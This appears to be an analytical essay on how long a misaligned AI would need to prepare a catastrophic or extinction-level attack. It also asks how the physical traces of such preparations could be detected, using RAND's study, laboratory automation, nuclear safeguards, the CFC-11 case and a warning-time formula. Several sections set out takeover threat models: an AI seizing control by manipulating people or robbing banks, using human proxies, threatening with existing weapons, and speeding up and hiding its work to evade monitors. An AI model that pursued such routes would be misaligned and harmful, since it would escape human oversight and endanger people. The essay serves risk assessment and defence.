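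### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, thinks RAND measured the wrong thing. Its reply on the discussion site LessWrong, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, points out that conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. In 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01 percent of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the Netherlands surrendered. The reply argues that an AI that took control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means and over any timespan. A comment on the post adds that "there's no hurry", since an AI that could not lose control would have billions of years.

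If this is right, the 300-year calculation should not reassure people. Preparation ends once nobody can stop the AI, and after that it could build its gas plants openly. The slow steps in RAND's scenarios might then all happen too late for a warning to help.

Rotterdam is a poor guide to how much preparation it takes to gain control. Germany had spent years expanding the industry that built the bombers, and its army had already been fighting inside the Netherlands for four days. The figure of 0.01 percent is the share of people who had to die before the Dutch gave up, and it leaves out everything the Germans had to build first. The Observatory suggests that an AI might need much less than the Germans did, because it could manipulate people through the media or rob banks electronically and hire whoever it needed. An AI that ruled this way would need few factories of its own, but its control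 would last only as long as people kept doing what it wanted.

The Observatory also objects that a superintelligence could use methods other than the three RAND's researchers thought of. One commenter replied that the post should have given a concrete example. Without one, nobody can estimate how long such a method would take, so the objection weakens RAND's conclusion but doesn't support any particular schedule.

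### How fast laboratories run

Robots have shortened some rounds of experiments to minutes. In a study published in May 2026, a laboratory called PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make a lead-free nanomaterial shine more brightly. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, the system mixed each sample in a tiny flowing droplet, measured the light it gave off and used the result to adjust the next recipe. Each round took six minutes on average, including the time to decide what to try next. At that pace, the nine tests that a perfect chooser needs in Luuk's simulation would take less than an hour.

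Other reactions take much longer. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues at the University of Toronto describe making quantum dots, which are crystals a few billionths of a metre across, in 96 small wells at once. Robots handled 19 stages of the work, but the mixtures then had to stay at 60 °C for eight hours. Those eight hours average out to five minutes per sample, slightly faster than PoLARIS, but all 96 samples made up a single round. If a project needed 120 rounds in which each result determined the next test, it would take 12 hours at PoLARIS's pace and 40 days at eight hours a round.

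The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, wants to use some automation in every experiment within five years. Its stated goal is for the pace of discovery to depend only on the physical or biological process under study. Samples would no longer wait for staff, but the process itself would still take what Kelly called calendar time.

How much calendar time experiments and manufacturing would still take varies greatly between fields. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in under a decade. They expect a smaller acceleration where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. To convey what a tenfold acceleration would feel like, they imagine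 the Manhattan Project starting in October 1926 and the first atomic bomb falling three months later. The example illustrates well how rushed politicians would be, but an AI could keep to that schedule only if workers also built the uranium plants ten times as fast, which better physics alone would not achieve.

People have also had to rebuild automated laboratories for each new kind of experiment, because a laboratory can usually run only the procedures it was built for. Aspuru-Guzik (2026), the senior scientist in the Toronto group, and his co-authors call this the bottleneck. Their AI system plans the layout of a laboratory, simulates it, teaches the robots the necessary skills and writes the workflows, and it can start from an empty room. Researchers still set the goals and approved the plans. Somebody would also have to deliver and install the robot arms and other equipment.

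People do even less of the work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where scientists have built AutoDNA. Its AI agents design and run DNA experiments from a single typed request, using more than 20 types of equipment. According to Freedom Bunker's *China's New 'AutoDNA' AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026), it matched the yields of expert-tuned DNA synthesis and ran concurrent procedures 3.2 times faster. People still restock the chemicals and service the machines. An AI in charge of such a laboratory would no longer need a skilled biologist at the bench, but its experiments would stop if nobody restocked the chemicals.

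These results matter most for plans that apply known science at small scale, where the main obstacle has been the need for practical skill. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* cites a 2025 RAND report which found that turning an AI's knowledge into a working biological weapon would still take specialised expertise and physical laboratory work. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) notes that RAND's team, in the extinction study, also pictured humans overseeing and carrying out a pathogen attack. The need for expertise is a real barrier, but it doesn't guarantee a long delay. An AI that found a competent helper, or gained the use of a sufficiently general automated laboratory, could get past it in a day. Among plans that need new physical work, the argument from slowness is weakest for small-scale ones.

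### Equipment and buildings

Heavy industry is slower. In the United States, buyers who ordered large power transformers in mid-2025 faced an average wait of about two and a half years. Manufacturers of large gas turbines had already committed much of their production for the rest of the decade. The most advanced chip factories depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, to print circuits onto silicon. ASML delivers only a few dozen of its top models a year. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024.

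These figures overstate how long a determined buyer would have to wait. Much of the two and a half years it takes to get a transformer, for example, is spent waiting for the manufacturer to start building it. An AI with plenty of money could shorten the wait by buying another customer's place in the queue or an old transformer from a closed factory. It could not do this for a thousand transformers, because manufacturers are already making them as fast as they can, so a large plan would face delays that a small one could avoid.

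Using an existing building also saves a lot of time. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI set up a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in Memphis in 122 days, according to the company. It moved into an empty appliance factory and brought in mobile gas turbines for power. Other firms had already made the chips and turbines, so the 122 days cover only the last step of a much longer process. An AI could save time in the same way wherever others had already built the facilities and equipment it needed.

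When no existing factory can make a product, even a government at war has to wait for one. Ford started building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in the spring of 1941. The plant completed its first aircraft in the autumn of 1942 and did not reach its goal of one bomber an hour until 1944. The project had ample money and was urgent, but Ford had to train workers, make tools and redesign the bomber for an assembly line. Better planning might have shortened this work. Still, the plant took about three years to reach full output, even with the rest of American industry to supply it.

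Robots could eventually do the building, but there are still few of them. Factories worldwide install roughly half a million industrial robots a year, most of which are bolted in place and repeat programmed movements. Making 20 million a year would take a fortyfold increase, or slightly more than five doublings.

### Machines that build more machines

Researchers at Forethought and elsewhere call the next stage an "industrial explosion", in which automated factories build more automated factories and growth no longer depends on the number of human workers. An invented example shows why this could be much faster than ordinary growth. Suppose machines worth $100 million can produce $80 million worth of new machines in a year, while $10 million worth wear out. If all the output goes into new machines, the stock grows to $170 million after a year and doubles in about 16 months. If people consume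 four-fifths of the output, only $16 million is left for new machines. After replacing the worn-out ones, the stock grows by 6 percent a year and takes about 12 years to double.

Today's economies consume about four-fifths of what they produce, according to Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. Investing more would achieve little, because a new factory is useless if nobody is free to work in it. If robots could staff new factories, almost all output could be invested in growth.

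Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow, using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Making aircraft takes aluminium, and making aluminium takes electricity and ore, so no industry can grow for long without its suppliers. Binder uses John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which all the industries can expand together. He finds that with American production methods from 2017, output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Doubling would take 20 months if half the output went to people instead of new machines, and closer to two years than one if the economy gave up fossil fuels.

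Making robots and chips ten times as expensive does not change the growth rate much, because they are a small fraction of total output. Binder also assumes no new technology, so better production methods would make growth faster still.

These speeds are for an economy that is already automated. Binder also modelled the transition from today's economy, which would start much more slowly because there are few capable robots and the machine tools to make more are scarce. He estimates that total production would take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, and robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years. Meanwhile, investors would bid against each other for machinery and construction workers, prices of physical goods would rise, and factories might employ more people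 than before.

So even someone who expects an industrial explosion expects several years of visible building before it begins. By Binder's figures, a misaligned AI whose plan depended on an automated economy would need a long time to prepare, although people might well do the building for it.

Binder's critics can question whether the industrial explosion would happen at all. His calculation assumes an AI that can do all human cognitive work at a competitive price, and he says current systems are not close to that. He answers doubts about robotics like those of Richards and colleagues by arguing that the machines themselves were never the main problem. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later underwater and in surgery, which shows that a machine can do skilled physical work if something competent controls it. He concedes that remote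 control was worthwhile only where a person could not go, so the examples don't show that machines can do every job as cheaply as a person. Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is an interview with Binder for Forethought's podcast. The person who introduced it in a note on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks Binder's work establishes that an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is.

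### An AI that still needs people

An AI's dependence on human labour, which Richards and colleagues described, also limits when it could act. RAND's team concluded that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI relies on "would almost certainly shut down" (quoted in The Sociable). An AI that wanted to survive would have to wait until the economy was automated, or act in a way that left the workers alive.

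The wait could be longer than Binder's growth figures suggest. He argues that a few tasks that only people can do would not hold back growth for long. If one task in 20 still needed humans, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. But an AI that killed those workers could not survive if the remaining 5 percent of tasks included, for example, repairing the machines that make chips. An economy could therefore grow explosively for years before an AI could do without people.

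On the other hand, an AI would not have to replace the whole economy. It would not need restaurants or hospitals, and Binder notes that an automated industrial sector could grow whether or not AI could replace doctors, lawyers and babysitters. Stockpiles would also shorten the time it needed people. If an AI needed eight years to build industry that could supply its own chips, and its existing chips and spare parts would last for five, it could do without people after three years, provided the machines it had by then could finish the job. Binder estimates how fast a self-sustaining industrial base could grow, but nobody knows how small one could be. Chip production is probably the hardest part to shrink, since it depends on thousands of specialised suppliers.

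Alternatively, the AI could take control and keep the human workers, as in the Observatory's scenario. It would not need to automate anything beforehand, because the same people would go on running the power plants. But these workers could stop work, so the AI would need some lasting means of making them obey.

A misaligned AI might also not care whether it survived. If its goal required only that something terrible happen once, it could act without planning for what came afterward. RAND's team would reply that such an AI could not kill everyone, because killing the last survivors requires further action after society has collapsed. That argument offers some reassurance about extinction, but much less about the deaths of several billion people.

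### Digital attacks and existing weapons

Some plans require almost no physical work, so slow factories give no protection against them. AI systems can already carry out many of the steps of a cyberattack themselves. The Straits Times reports that an attacker used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to break into nine Mexican government agencies. The attacker gave the models tasks and left them to work out the steps. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the attack compromised some 400 million records, including tax, vehicle and patient data. A person chose the targets, and stealing records falls far short of disempowering a country. But the attack required no construction or new equipment, only computers that other people already owned and ran.

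Nuclear weapons are a different case because governments did all the slow work decades ago. The uranium plants, missiles and submarines already exist, so an AI would only need to cause the weapons to be used. RAND's team considered three ways this could happen: a government might put AI into its chain of decisions, an AI might deceive the officials who can order a launch, or it might gain unauthorised control of the systems. They concluded that strict safeguards make this impossible "at present", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times, but that this could change if governments brought AI into the decision chain or an AI gained access without permission. The safeguards are rules and locks, which a government can weaken very quickly, and nobody would have to build a factory first.

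The Observatory points out that RAND's team treated deception and unauthorised control as serious risks and called them non-existential mainly because some people would survive a nuclear winter. An AI that depended on human maintainers would have its own reason to avoid a nuclear war, which would deprive it of much of its electricity and most of its technicians. It could make a credible threat without losing either, using weapons that have been ready for decades.

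## What traces physical preparations leave and who looks for them

An AI that only had to misuse what already exists would leave little physical evidence. A plan that needs new equipment, materials or buildings leaves traces, such as orders, payments, emissions, power use or people who know about the plan. These traces reveal a preparation only if someone collects them and can tell them apart from ordinary business. For example, anyone can see a lorry outside a warehouse, but hardly anyone would learn much from it.

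### Orders, shipments and payments

Orders are often the earliest trace, because a project that cannot make its own equipment has to buy it. The supplier learns of the purchase first, then shippers, insurers and customs officers. In most industrial countries, a company also needs a government licence to export certain machine tools, chemicals, biological equipment and nuclear components. Supplier countries agree on what to control in groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological goods.

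An order's contents matter more than its size. A single listed machine may require a licence, while a thousand ordinary pumps usually would not, unless the exporter had reason to suspect what they were for. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe how intelligence agencies use pattern-recognition software to find illicit purchases in trade, financial and shipping records. They also warn that orders may become a weaker trace, because a weapons programme that can design and 3D-print its own parts has less to buy.

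Banks have to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions to the government. American banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000, but they judge an ordinary transfer mainly by whether it fits the customer. A $2 million payment for laboratory equipment would look strange from a restaurant but routine from a drug company. Banks and other firms in the United States filed more than four million reports of suspicious activity in 2023, so a flagged payment may never get close attention. The staff who write these reports mostly look for money laundering, fraud and terrorist financing.

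### Power, heat and buildings

Heavy industrial work uses energy, which electricity companies meter, and gives off heat, which infrared sensors on satellites can detect. The size of these traces depends heavily on the process. *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, published in 2005 by the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, compares two ways of making material for about ten bombs a year. A reactor producing plutonium at that rate would release some 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, and would be practically impossible to hide, according to the study. A plant that enriches uranium in centrifuges would use about 300 kilowatts, less than an eight-hundredth as much, and occupy about 10,000 square metres of floor, which is comparable to many large commercial buildings.

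An AI's own hardware is far more conspicuous than a centrifuge plant in its power use. The 100,000 chips that xAI installed in Memphis draw more than 100 megawatts, including cooling. But people expect an AI company to use a lot of power, and an electricity meter doesn't show what the chips are computing.

Satellites can also photograph buildings. Governments used to have a near-monopoly on such pictures, but Allison and Herzog note that commercial satellites now supply high-resolution images daily. These easily show a building the size of a house, but it is harder to work out what happens inside. According to the National Academies, analysts can readily identify uranium mines, reactors and the enormous enrichment plants of the early Cold War by their distinctive features. But a house-sized building could hold hundreds of finished nuclear weapons with few outward signs. An AI applying known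 science might need only a small laboratory, which would be at least as hard to pick out.

### Emissions and waste

Factories release traces of the materials they handle into the air and water, and these traces can reveal what a plant makes. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, wipe surfaces inside a plant with filter paper and analyse the particles. They found plutonium at a North Korean plant and highly enriched uranium at an Iranian one this way. The National Academies judged that such samples would very likely expose any significant secret production at a site that inspectors could enter.

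Finding an unknown site from a distance is harder. A 1999 IAEA study, which the National Academies summarise, considered a network of 26 air-sampling stations in the Middle East. The stations would probably detect a plant separating plutonium from used reactor fuel anywhere in the region where one could plausibly operate. They would detect a small centrifuge plant in only a tiny fraction of that region, because such a plant might release no more than a gram of enriched uranium a year.

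### Specialists and missing publications

South Africa's secret programme, which built six nuclear bombs, reportedly employed about 1,000 people, with no more than 300 at a time. Thousands more probably worked in uranium mining and enrichment. The National Academies estimated that even an experienced country would need at least several hundred people for a fully secret programme, and any one of them might talk. No authority keeps a general register of who has hired whom, so the people most likely to notice are former colleagues, competing employers and intelligence services. They would have a good chance of noticing a hundred experts leaving a small field, but very little chance of noticing three technicians changing jobs. Automated laboratories such as AutoDNA need fewer skilled people, so they leave less hiring to notice.

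Scientists who move to secret work also stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists no longer published papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Flyorov could notice this because the field was small, its leaders were famous and they had all stopped publishing at about the same time. An AI that did its own research would have no publication record to interrupt. Leading AI companies also withhold many of their methods for commercial reasons, so silence from them is not a sign of anything unusual.

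### How much a country could hide

The National Academies also estimated the largest nuclear activity that might escape notice, and judged new production hard to conceal. They thought a country that had declared its nuclear facilities and accepted inspections was very unlikely to keep a complete weapons programme secret over time. They based this partly on the record of American intelligence, which they considered good, although international inspectors had largely missed Iraq's programme before 1991.

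Existing material is much easier to hide, because nobody can measure a large stock exactly. The United States' own records showed 2.8 tons more plutonium than officials could find in stockpiles or explain by nuclear tests, waste and other losses. The gap was 2.5 percent of all the plutonium the country had acquired, and the National Academies attributed it to errors in measurement, estimation and record keeping. A foreign inspector who found such a gap would have to decide whether it came from similar errors or from cheating.

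The study illustrates this with a country that owns 100 tons of material, which inspectors can estimate to within 2 tons at 95 percent confidence. If the country hides 0.4 tons and declares 99.6, its declaration has a 94 percent chance of falling within the inspectors' margin of error. If it hides 2 tons, and the inspectors' errors follow a bell curve, the chance is about 50 percent. If it hides 4 tons, the chance is below 3 percent.

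The National Academies judged that Russia and the United States could each probably hide enough material for several hundred weapons from a statistical check. Britain, France and China could each hide enough for one or two dozen, and India, Israel and Pakistan enough for one or two at most. An informant or an intercepted message could still expose a hidden stock. These estimates are more than twenty years old and cover only nuclear material, but in any industry, a secret project that uses 0.4 percent of output is much harder to find in the accounts than one that uses 4 percent.

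### The watching systems in 2026

Several kinds of organisation collect these traces, each for its own purpose.

| System | Who runs it | What it covers | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | IAEA | Nuclear material and the plants that handle it | States |
| Chemical declarations and inspections | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Listed chemicals and larger chemical plants | States |
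| Export controls | National governments | Sensitive goods crossing borders | States, smugglers and armed groups |
| Screening of DNA orders | Companies that make synthetic DNA | Ordered sequences and the customers who order them | Criminals and careless buyers |
| Disease surveillance | Health authorities and the World Health Organization | Unusual illness | Outbreaks of any origin |
| Atmospheric monitoring | Research networks and the nuclear test-ban organisation | Trace gases and radioactive particles | Pollution and nuclear tests |

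Nuclear safeguards are probably the most intensive of these. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* adds that inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field, at over 1,400 facilities. Even so, the IAEA can confirm for only some countries that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. In June 2026 the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, noted that the agency had drawn this "broader conclusion" for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others.

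Iran shows how much detection depends on access. Inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily until Israel and the United States bombed several of them in June 2025. Iran then shut the inspectors out of nearly all its facilities. *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the agency also had not confirmed the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared the day before the bombing started.

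Satellites continued to photograph Iran throughout. In a June report, the IAEA (2026) said it had told Iran that commercial images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan that stored enriched uranium. The pictures could not show what the vehicles were carrying. RTTNews' *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council in October that satellite monitoring is no substitute for access on the ground. The inspectors knew how much uranium they were looking for and had a good idea of where it had been, but anyone looking for an AI's preparations would probably start without knowing how much material to look for or where.

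Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every country has joined, governments declare plants that make or use certain chemicals, and inspectors visit some of them. The thresholds for declaration are lowest for known weapons agents. For many ordinary organic chemicals, a plant must be declared only if it makes more than 200 tonnes a year, so the rules deliberately leave out much small-scale chemistry. A member state can also demand a challenge inspection of an undeclared site, but no state did so in the convention's first 25 years.

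Companies that make synthetic DNA can stop a biological project much earlier. Many compare each order with databases of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. The larger companies began this screening voluntarily, and coverage still differs between companies and countries. Even a very small order can stand out if it contains a dangerous sequence.

Disease surveillance usually comes too late to warn of preparations. Doctors, laboratories and wastewater programmes look for unusual infections, and governments must tell the World Health Organization about potential international emergencies within 24 hours of assessing them. Unless an accident infected somebody during the preparations, the first cases they found would be people made ill by the attack itself. Surveillance could still save many lives by speeding up the response.

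### When the actor is software

Physical traces do not depend on who causes them. A reactor gives off the same heat whether a general or an AI ordered it, and a DNA company can recognise a dangerous sequence whoever sends it. Monitoring works less well against an AI when it depends on knowing who is acting. A treaty inspector questions a government, which has territory, officials and a reputation to protect. An AI has none of these, and the government of the country where its laboratory was could truthfully declare that it knew of no secret project. Customer checks have the same weakness. If an AI worked through a human proxy, a person or firm that carries out physical steps for it, knowingly or not, the checks would apply to the proxy, which might have a clean record.

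Suspicion also affects how people interpret evidence. The National Academies point out that an accounting discrepancy strengthens the case against a country much more if inspectors already think it is probably cheating. Suppose a discrepancy is ten times as likely under a secret project as under honest error. It should raise an inspector's estimate of the chance of a secret project from 20 percent to about 71 percent, but from 0.1 percent to only about 1 percent, and an inspector at 1 percent would reasonably go on assuming a mistake. Few customs officers or bank clerks start with any suspicion that an AI is behind a purchase.

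Allison and Herzog write about states that use AI to build weapons in secret, not about an AI acting for itself, but their argument about pace applies to both. Their model subtracts an index of the world's ability to detect a weapons programme from an index of a state's ability to hide one. The starting values of 50 for detection and 20 for hiding reflect their judgement that detection is currently ahead, and are not measurements. In the model, the technology that helps states hide programmes improves quickly and smoothly because companies develop it for other markets, while detection improves in steps.

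In the past, those steps followed crises. Governments gave the IAEA broader inspection rights after the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme, and learned to combine trade and shipping data after the exposure of the network through which the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan sold nuclear technology. Learning from failures this way works only if people survive the first failure and still have the power to make changes. AI could also improve detection. Allison and Herzog describe early work on analysing satellite images automatically, but they expect bureaucracy, secrecy and concerns about sovereignty to delay AI's use.

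### The banned gas CFC-11

The illegal revival of CFC-11 production shows how long people can take to find the source of a trace. Manufacturers once used this gas widely to make insulating foam. It damages the ozone layer, so governments agreed under the Montreal Protocol to end production worldwide by 2010. Old foam and cooling equipment still leaked the gas, but its concentration in the atmosphere was falling, and scientists expected the decline to continue.

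After 2012, the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell only about half as fast as before. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, estimated that emissions had risen from 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Members of the team had presented the slower decline at conferences in 2016, but they were still asking whether changes in how air moves and how the atmosphere breaks the gas down had caused it. Even in 2018 they thought such changes might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions.

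Two other observations made new production the most likely explanation. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which suggested a new source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, several industrial pollutants had risen and fallen together each autumn for years, when winds brought air from eastern Asia, but CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only after 2012. The team published its findings in May 2018, about five years after emissions rose, and could trace the source only to eastern Asia.

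Investigators found users of CFC-11 within two months. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Blowing It* (2018) presented evidence that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces used the gas to make foam, and executives described this as common practice. The investigators could work quickly because the atmospheric study had identified the gas and the region, and few industries had much use for it.

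It took until May 2019 to locate the emissions. Another group of scientists combined measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with computer models of how wind carries pollution. In Dialogue Earth, they describe tracing an increase of around 7,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of the global increase, to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Too few stations were close enough to other possible sources, and The Conversation (2019) reported that the study had exposed shortcomings in the networks that detect regional emissions.

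By then, CFC-11 emissions were already falling. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, found that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes in a single year, to 52,000 tonnes in 2019, close to the level before the increase. They think stronger enforcement in China and elsewhere was the probable cause. Publication may not explain the whole decline, since measurements of related chemicals suggest that production in eastern China was already declining in 2017 and 2018.

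About three years passed before scientists publicly discussed the anomaly, and another two before they attributed it to new production. Locating about half of the source took one more year, and by the end of that year emissions were back to their old level. People responded fairly quickly once they understood what was happening, but a secret project that needed only four years would have finished by then.

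The emissions also revealed only part of the activity, because most of the new gas stayed inside the foam. Montzka and colleagues estimated in 2021 that factories had made between 25,000 and 100,000 unreported tonnes a year, about two to eight times the increase in emissions the team first measured. Chinese inspectors found only a small part of that production.

RAND's scenario of an AI heating the planet with industrial gases would be much easier to detect. First-year output of one million tonnes would be 77 times the CFC-11 increase. Even if only 4 percent escaped, the lower estimate for losses during CFC-11 production, 40,000 tonnes would reach the air, three times the increase that scientists detected. Stations would have to be measuring that particular gas, and scientists might again spend time ruling out natural causes, but a plan on that scale would take years to complete. By 2021,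 scientists still had not identified the regions responsible for the rest of the much smaller CFC-11 increase.

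## How to calculate warning time

Detection as slow as it was with CFC-11 could come too late, depending on how long an AI's preparations take and how quickly people can respond. A short formula combines these quantities and shows how much an AI could gain by working faster or more quietly.

### The formula

The detection rate, written λ (lambda), is the chance per month that somebody recognises a hidden preparation, given that nobody has recognised it yet. If λ stays constant, the chance that somebody has recognised it by month t is

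1 − exp(−λt)

The term exp(−λt) is the chance that the preparation is still secret after t months. It shrinks by the same proportion every month. With λ at 5 percent a month, the preparation has an even chance of staying secret for about 14 months.

People also need time to act. If the preparation takes T months and the response takes R months, a warning is useful only if it comes before month T − R. The chance of detection in time is therefore

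1 − exp(−λ(T − R))

If the response takes at least as long as the preparation, the chance is zero, however closely people are watching.

Suppose, for illustration, that a preparation takes 24 months, the detection rate is 5 percent a month and governments need six months to respond. A warning helps if it comes in the first 18 months. Since 0.05 × 18 = 0.9, the chance of detection in time is 1 − exp(−0.9), or 59 percent. The table compares this project with three versions that take half as long. The response takes six months in every case.

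| Version of the project | Duration | λ per month | Months in which a warning helps | Chance of detection in time | Chance of detection before completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 months | 5% | 18 | 59% | 70% |
| Twice as fast, equally visible | 12 months | 5% | 6 | 26% | 45% |
| Twice as fast, half as visible | 12 months | 2.5% | 6 | 14% | 26% |
| Twice as fast, twice as visible | 12 months | 10% | 6 | 45% | 70% |

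If a misaligned AI's preparations take 24 months and people need six months to respond, a warning is useful only if it comes in the first 18 months. If the preparations take 12 months instead, the warning must come in the first six. Halving the duration therefore cuts the chance of a useful warning by more than half, because the response still takes six months.

Working faster can make an AI's preparations harder to hide. To finish in half the time, it might have to run twice as many experiments at once, hire twice as many people or use twice as many suppliers. If that doubled λ, the chance that somebody noticed before completion would stay at 70 percent. More of the warnings would come too late, so the chance of detection in time would fall to 45 percent. It would fall to 14 percent if the AI both worked faster and hid better, as people who fear a superintelligence usually expect.

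For the AI to gain nothing, λ would have to triple, to 15 percent a month. Whether it would rise that much depends on how the AI saves time. If the AI replaces experiments with thinking, it places fewer orders, and λ may not rise at all. If it instead runs dependent rounds at the same time by preparing for every possible outcome, it needs many more experiments, and λ could rise far more than threefold.

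A faster response helps most against short projects. Cutting the response time from six months to three raises the chance of stopping the original project only from 59 to 65 percent. For the 12-month project at the same λ, the same cut raises the chance from 26 to 36 percent. Increasing λ by 50 percent would have the same effect on the 12-month project.

The average warning time can be misleading because it combines some very early warnings with many cases in which there is no warning. In the original example, the average is ten months if undetected projects count as zero. The response takes six months, yet people would still fail to stop the project 41 percent of the time.

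### Timely detection of nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have long planned around a similar calculation. They start with the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which somebody might be able to make one bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. They then estimate the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. In its 2022 safeguards glossary, the IAEA puts this at 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three months for the same materials in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, so they leave out the years that those earlier steps might take.

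Conversion times determine how often inspectors need to check. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA set a goal of detecting a sudden diversion within one month for weapons-usable material that has not been in a reactor, three months for such material in used fuel, and one year for material that would need further processing to become weapons-usable. It allowed longer intervals in countries where it had concluded there was no undeclared material or activity.

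The IAEA also specified that an accounting check at the "high" level should have a 90 percent chance of detecting a diversion, and one at the "low" level a 20 percent chance. A 90 percent chance of detection within the 18 months available in the illustrative example would require a λ of about 13 percent a month. Inspectors could raise their chances by treating smaller discrepancies as suspicious, but they would then have to investigate more innocent ones. The IAEA usually accepts a false alarm in no more than 5 percent of tests. At that rate, one test a year at each of 1,400 facilities would produce up to about 70 false alarms a year.

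For the most dangerous material, the one-month goal is longer than the 7 to 10 days that conversion takes. If inspectors came every 30 days and a state removed metal on a random day, the next inspection would fall within ten days of the removal only a third of the time. A state that knew the schedule could remove the metal the day after a visit, although cameras, seals and short-notice inspections make this harder.

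The standard also sets the deadline for detection at the end of the conversion, so it sets aside no time for a response (R = 0 in the formula). There is a little slack because the conversion time excludes transport and final assembly. The IAEA also relies on deterrence, since a state that expects early discovery may never start. An AI might be deterred in the same way, but only if it had something to lose and believed that people would probably detect it.

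Inspectors cannot always meet their goals. By November 2026, they had gone about 17 months without verifying Iran's highly enriched uranium, which they would normally verify every month. Outsiders also have trouble judging the IAEA's performance elsewhere. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington (FDD 2017) complained that the agency still required inspectors to meet minimum goals but no longer included the results in its annual safeguards report.

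### Allison and Herzog's index

The detection rate is likely to change as technology improves. Allison and Herzog model such a change for secret nuclear weapons programmes over ten years. Their Relative Advantage Index is the ability to hide minus the ability to detect, and it starts at −30 (20 minus 50). Detectors have the advantage while the index is below zero, but a secret programme will probably escape them if it rises above zero.

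In the model, the ability to hide grows along an S-shaped curve and cannot exceed 120, because Allison and Herzog expect materials and physics to limit even a state with excellent design software. Detection normally improves by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. They compare this with a "moonshot" programme that adds 12 points in year 1 and 10 points in each of years 3 and 6, and makes detection more sensitive to the index.

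Allison and Herzog assume that a state starts a secret weapons programme somewhere in the world about once every 20 years. They call this rate of attempts λ, which is different from the detection rate. In some runs, the rate of attempts rises up to fourfold once hiding has become much easier. The table shows the chance that at least one programme escapes detection within ten years. Allison and Herzog give the crossing time for limited AI, and the other two crossing times come from their equations.

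| AI progress | Assumed doubling time for the ability to hide | Hiding overtakes detection (normal upgrades) | Normal upgrades | Moonshot | Normal upgrades, more attempts | Moonshot, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 3 years | after 6.3 years | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive | 25 months | after 4.4 years | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative | 7 months | after 1.1 years | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

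The moonshot nearly eliminates the risk if AI progress is slow and roughly halves it at the middle speed. At the fastest speed it delays the crossing by only about four months, so it makes almost no difference unless states respond to easier hiding with more attempts. Allison and Herzog conclude that in that case governments would do better to restrict the technologies that make hiding easier, or to give states fewer reasons to want nuclear weapons. They also find that when hiding improves quickly, bringing a detection upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling the upgrade's size does.

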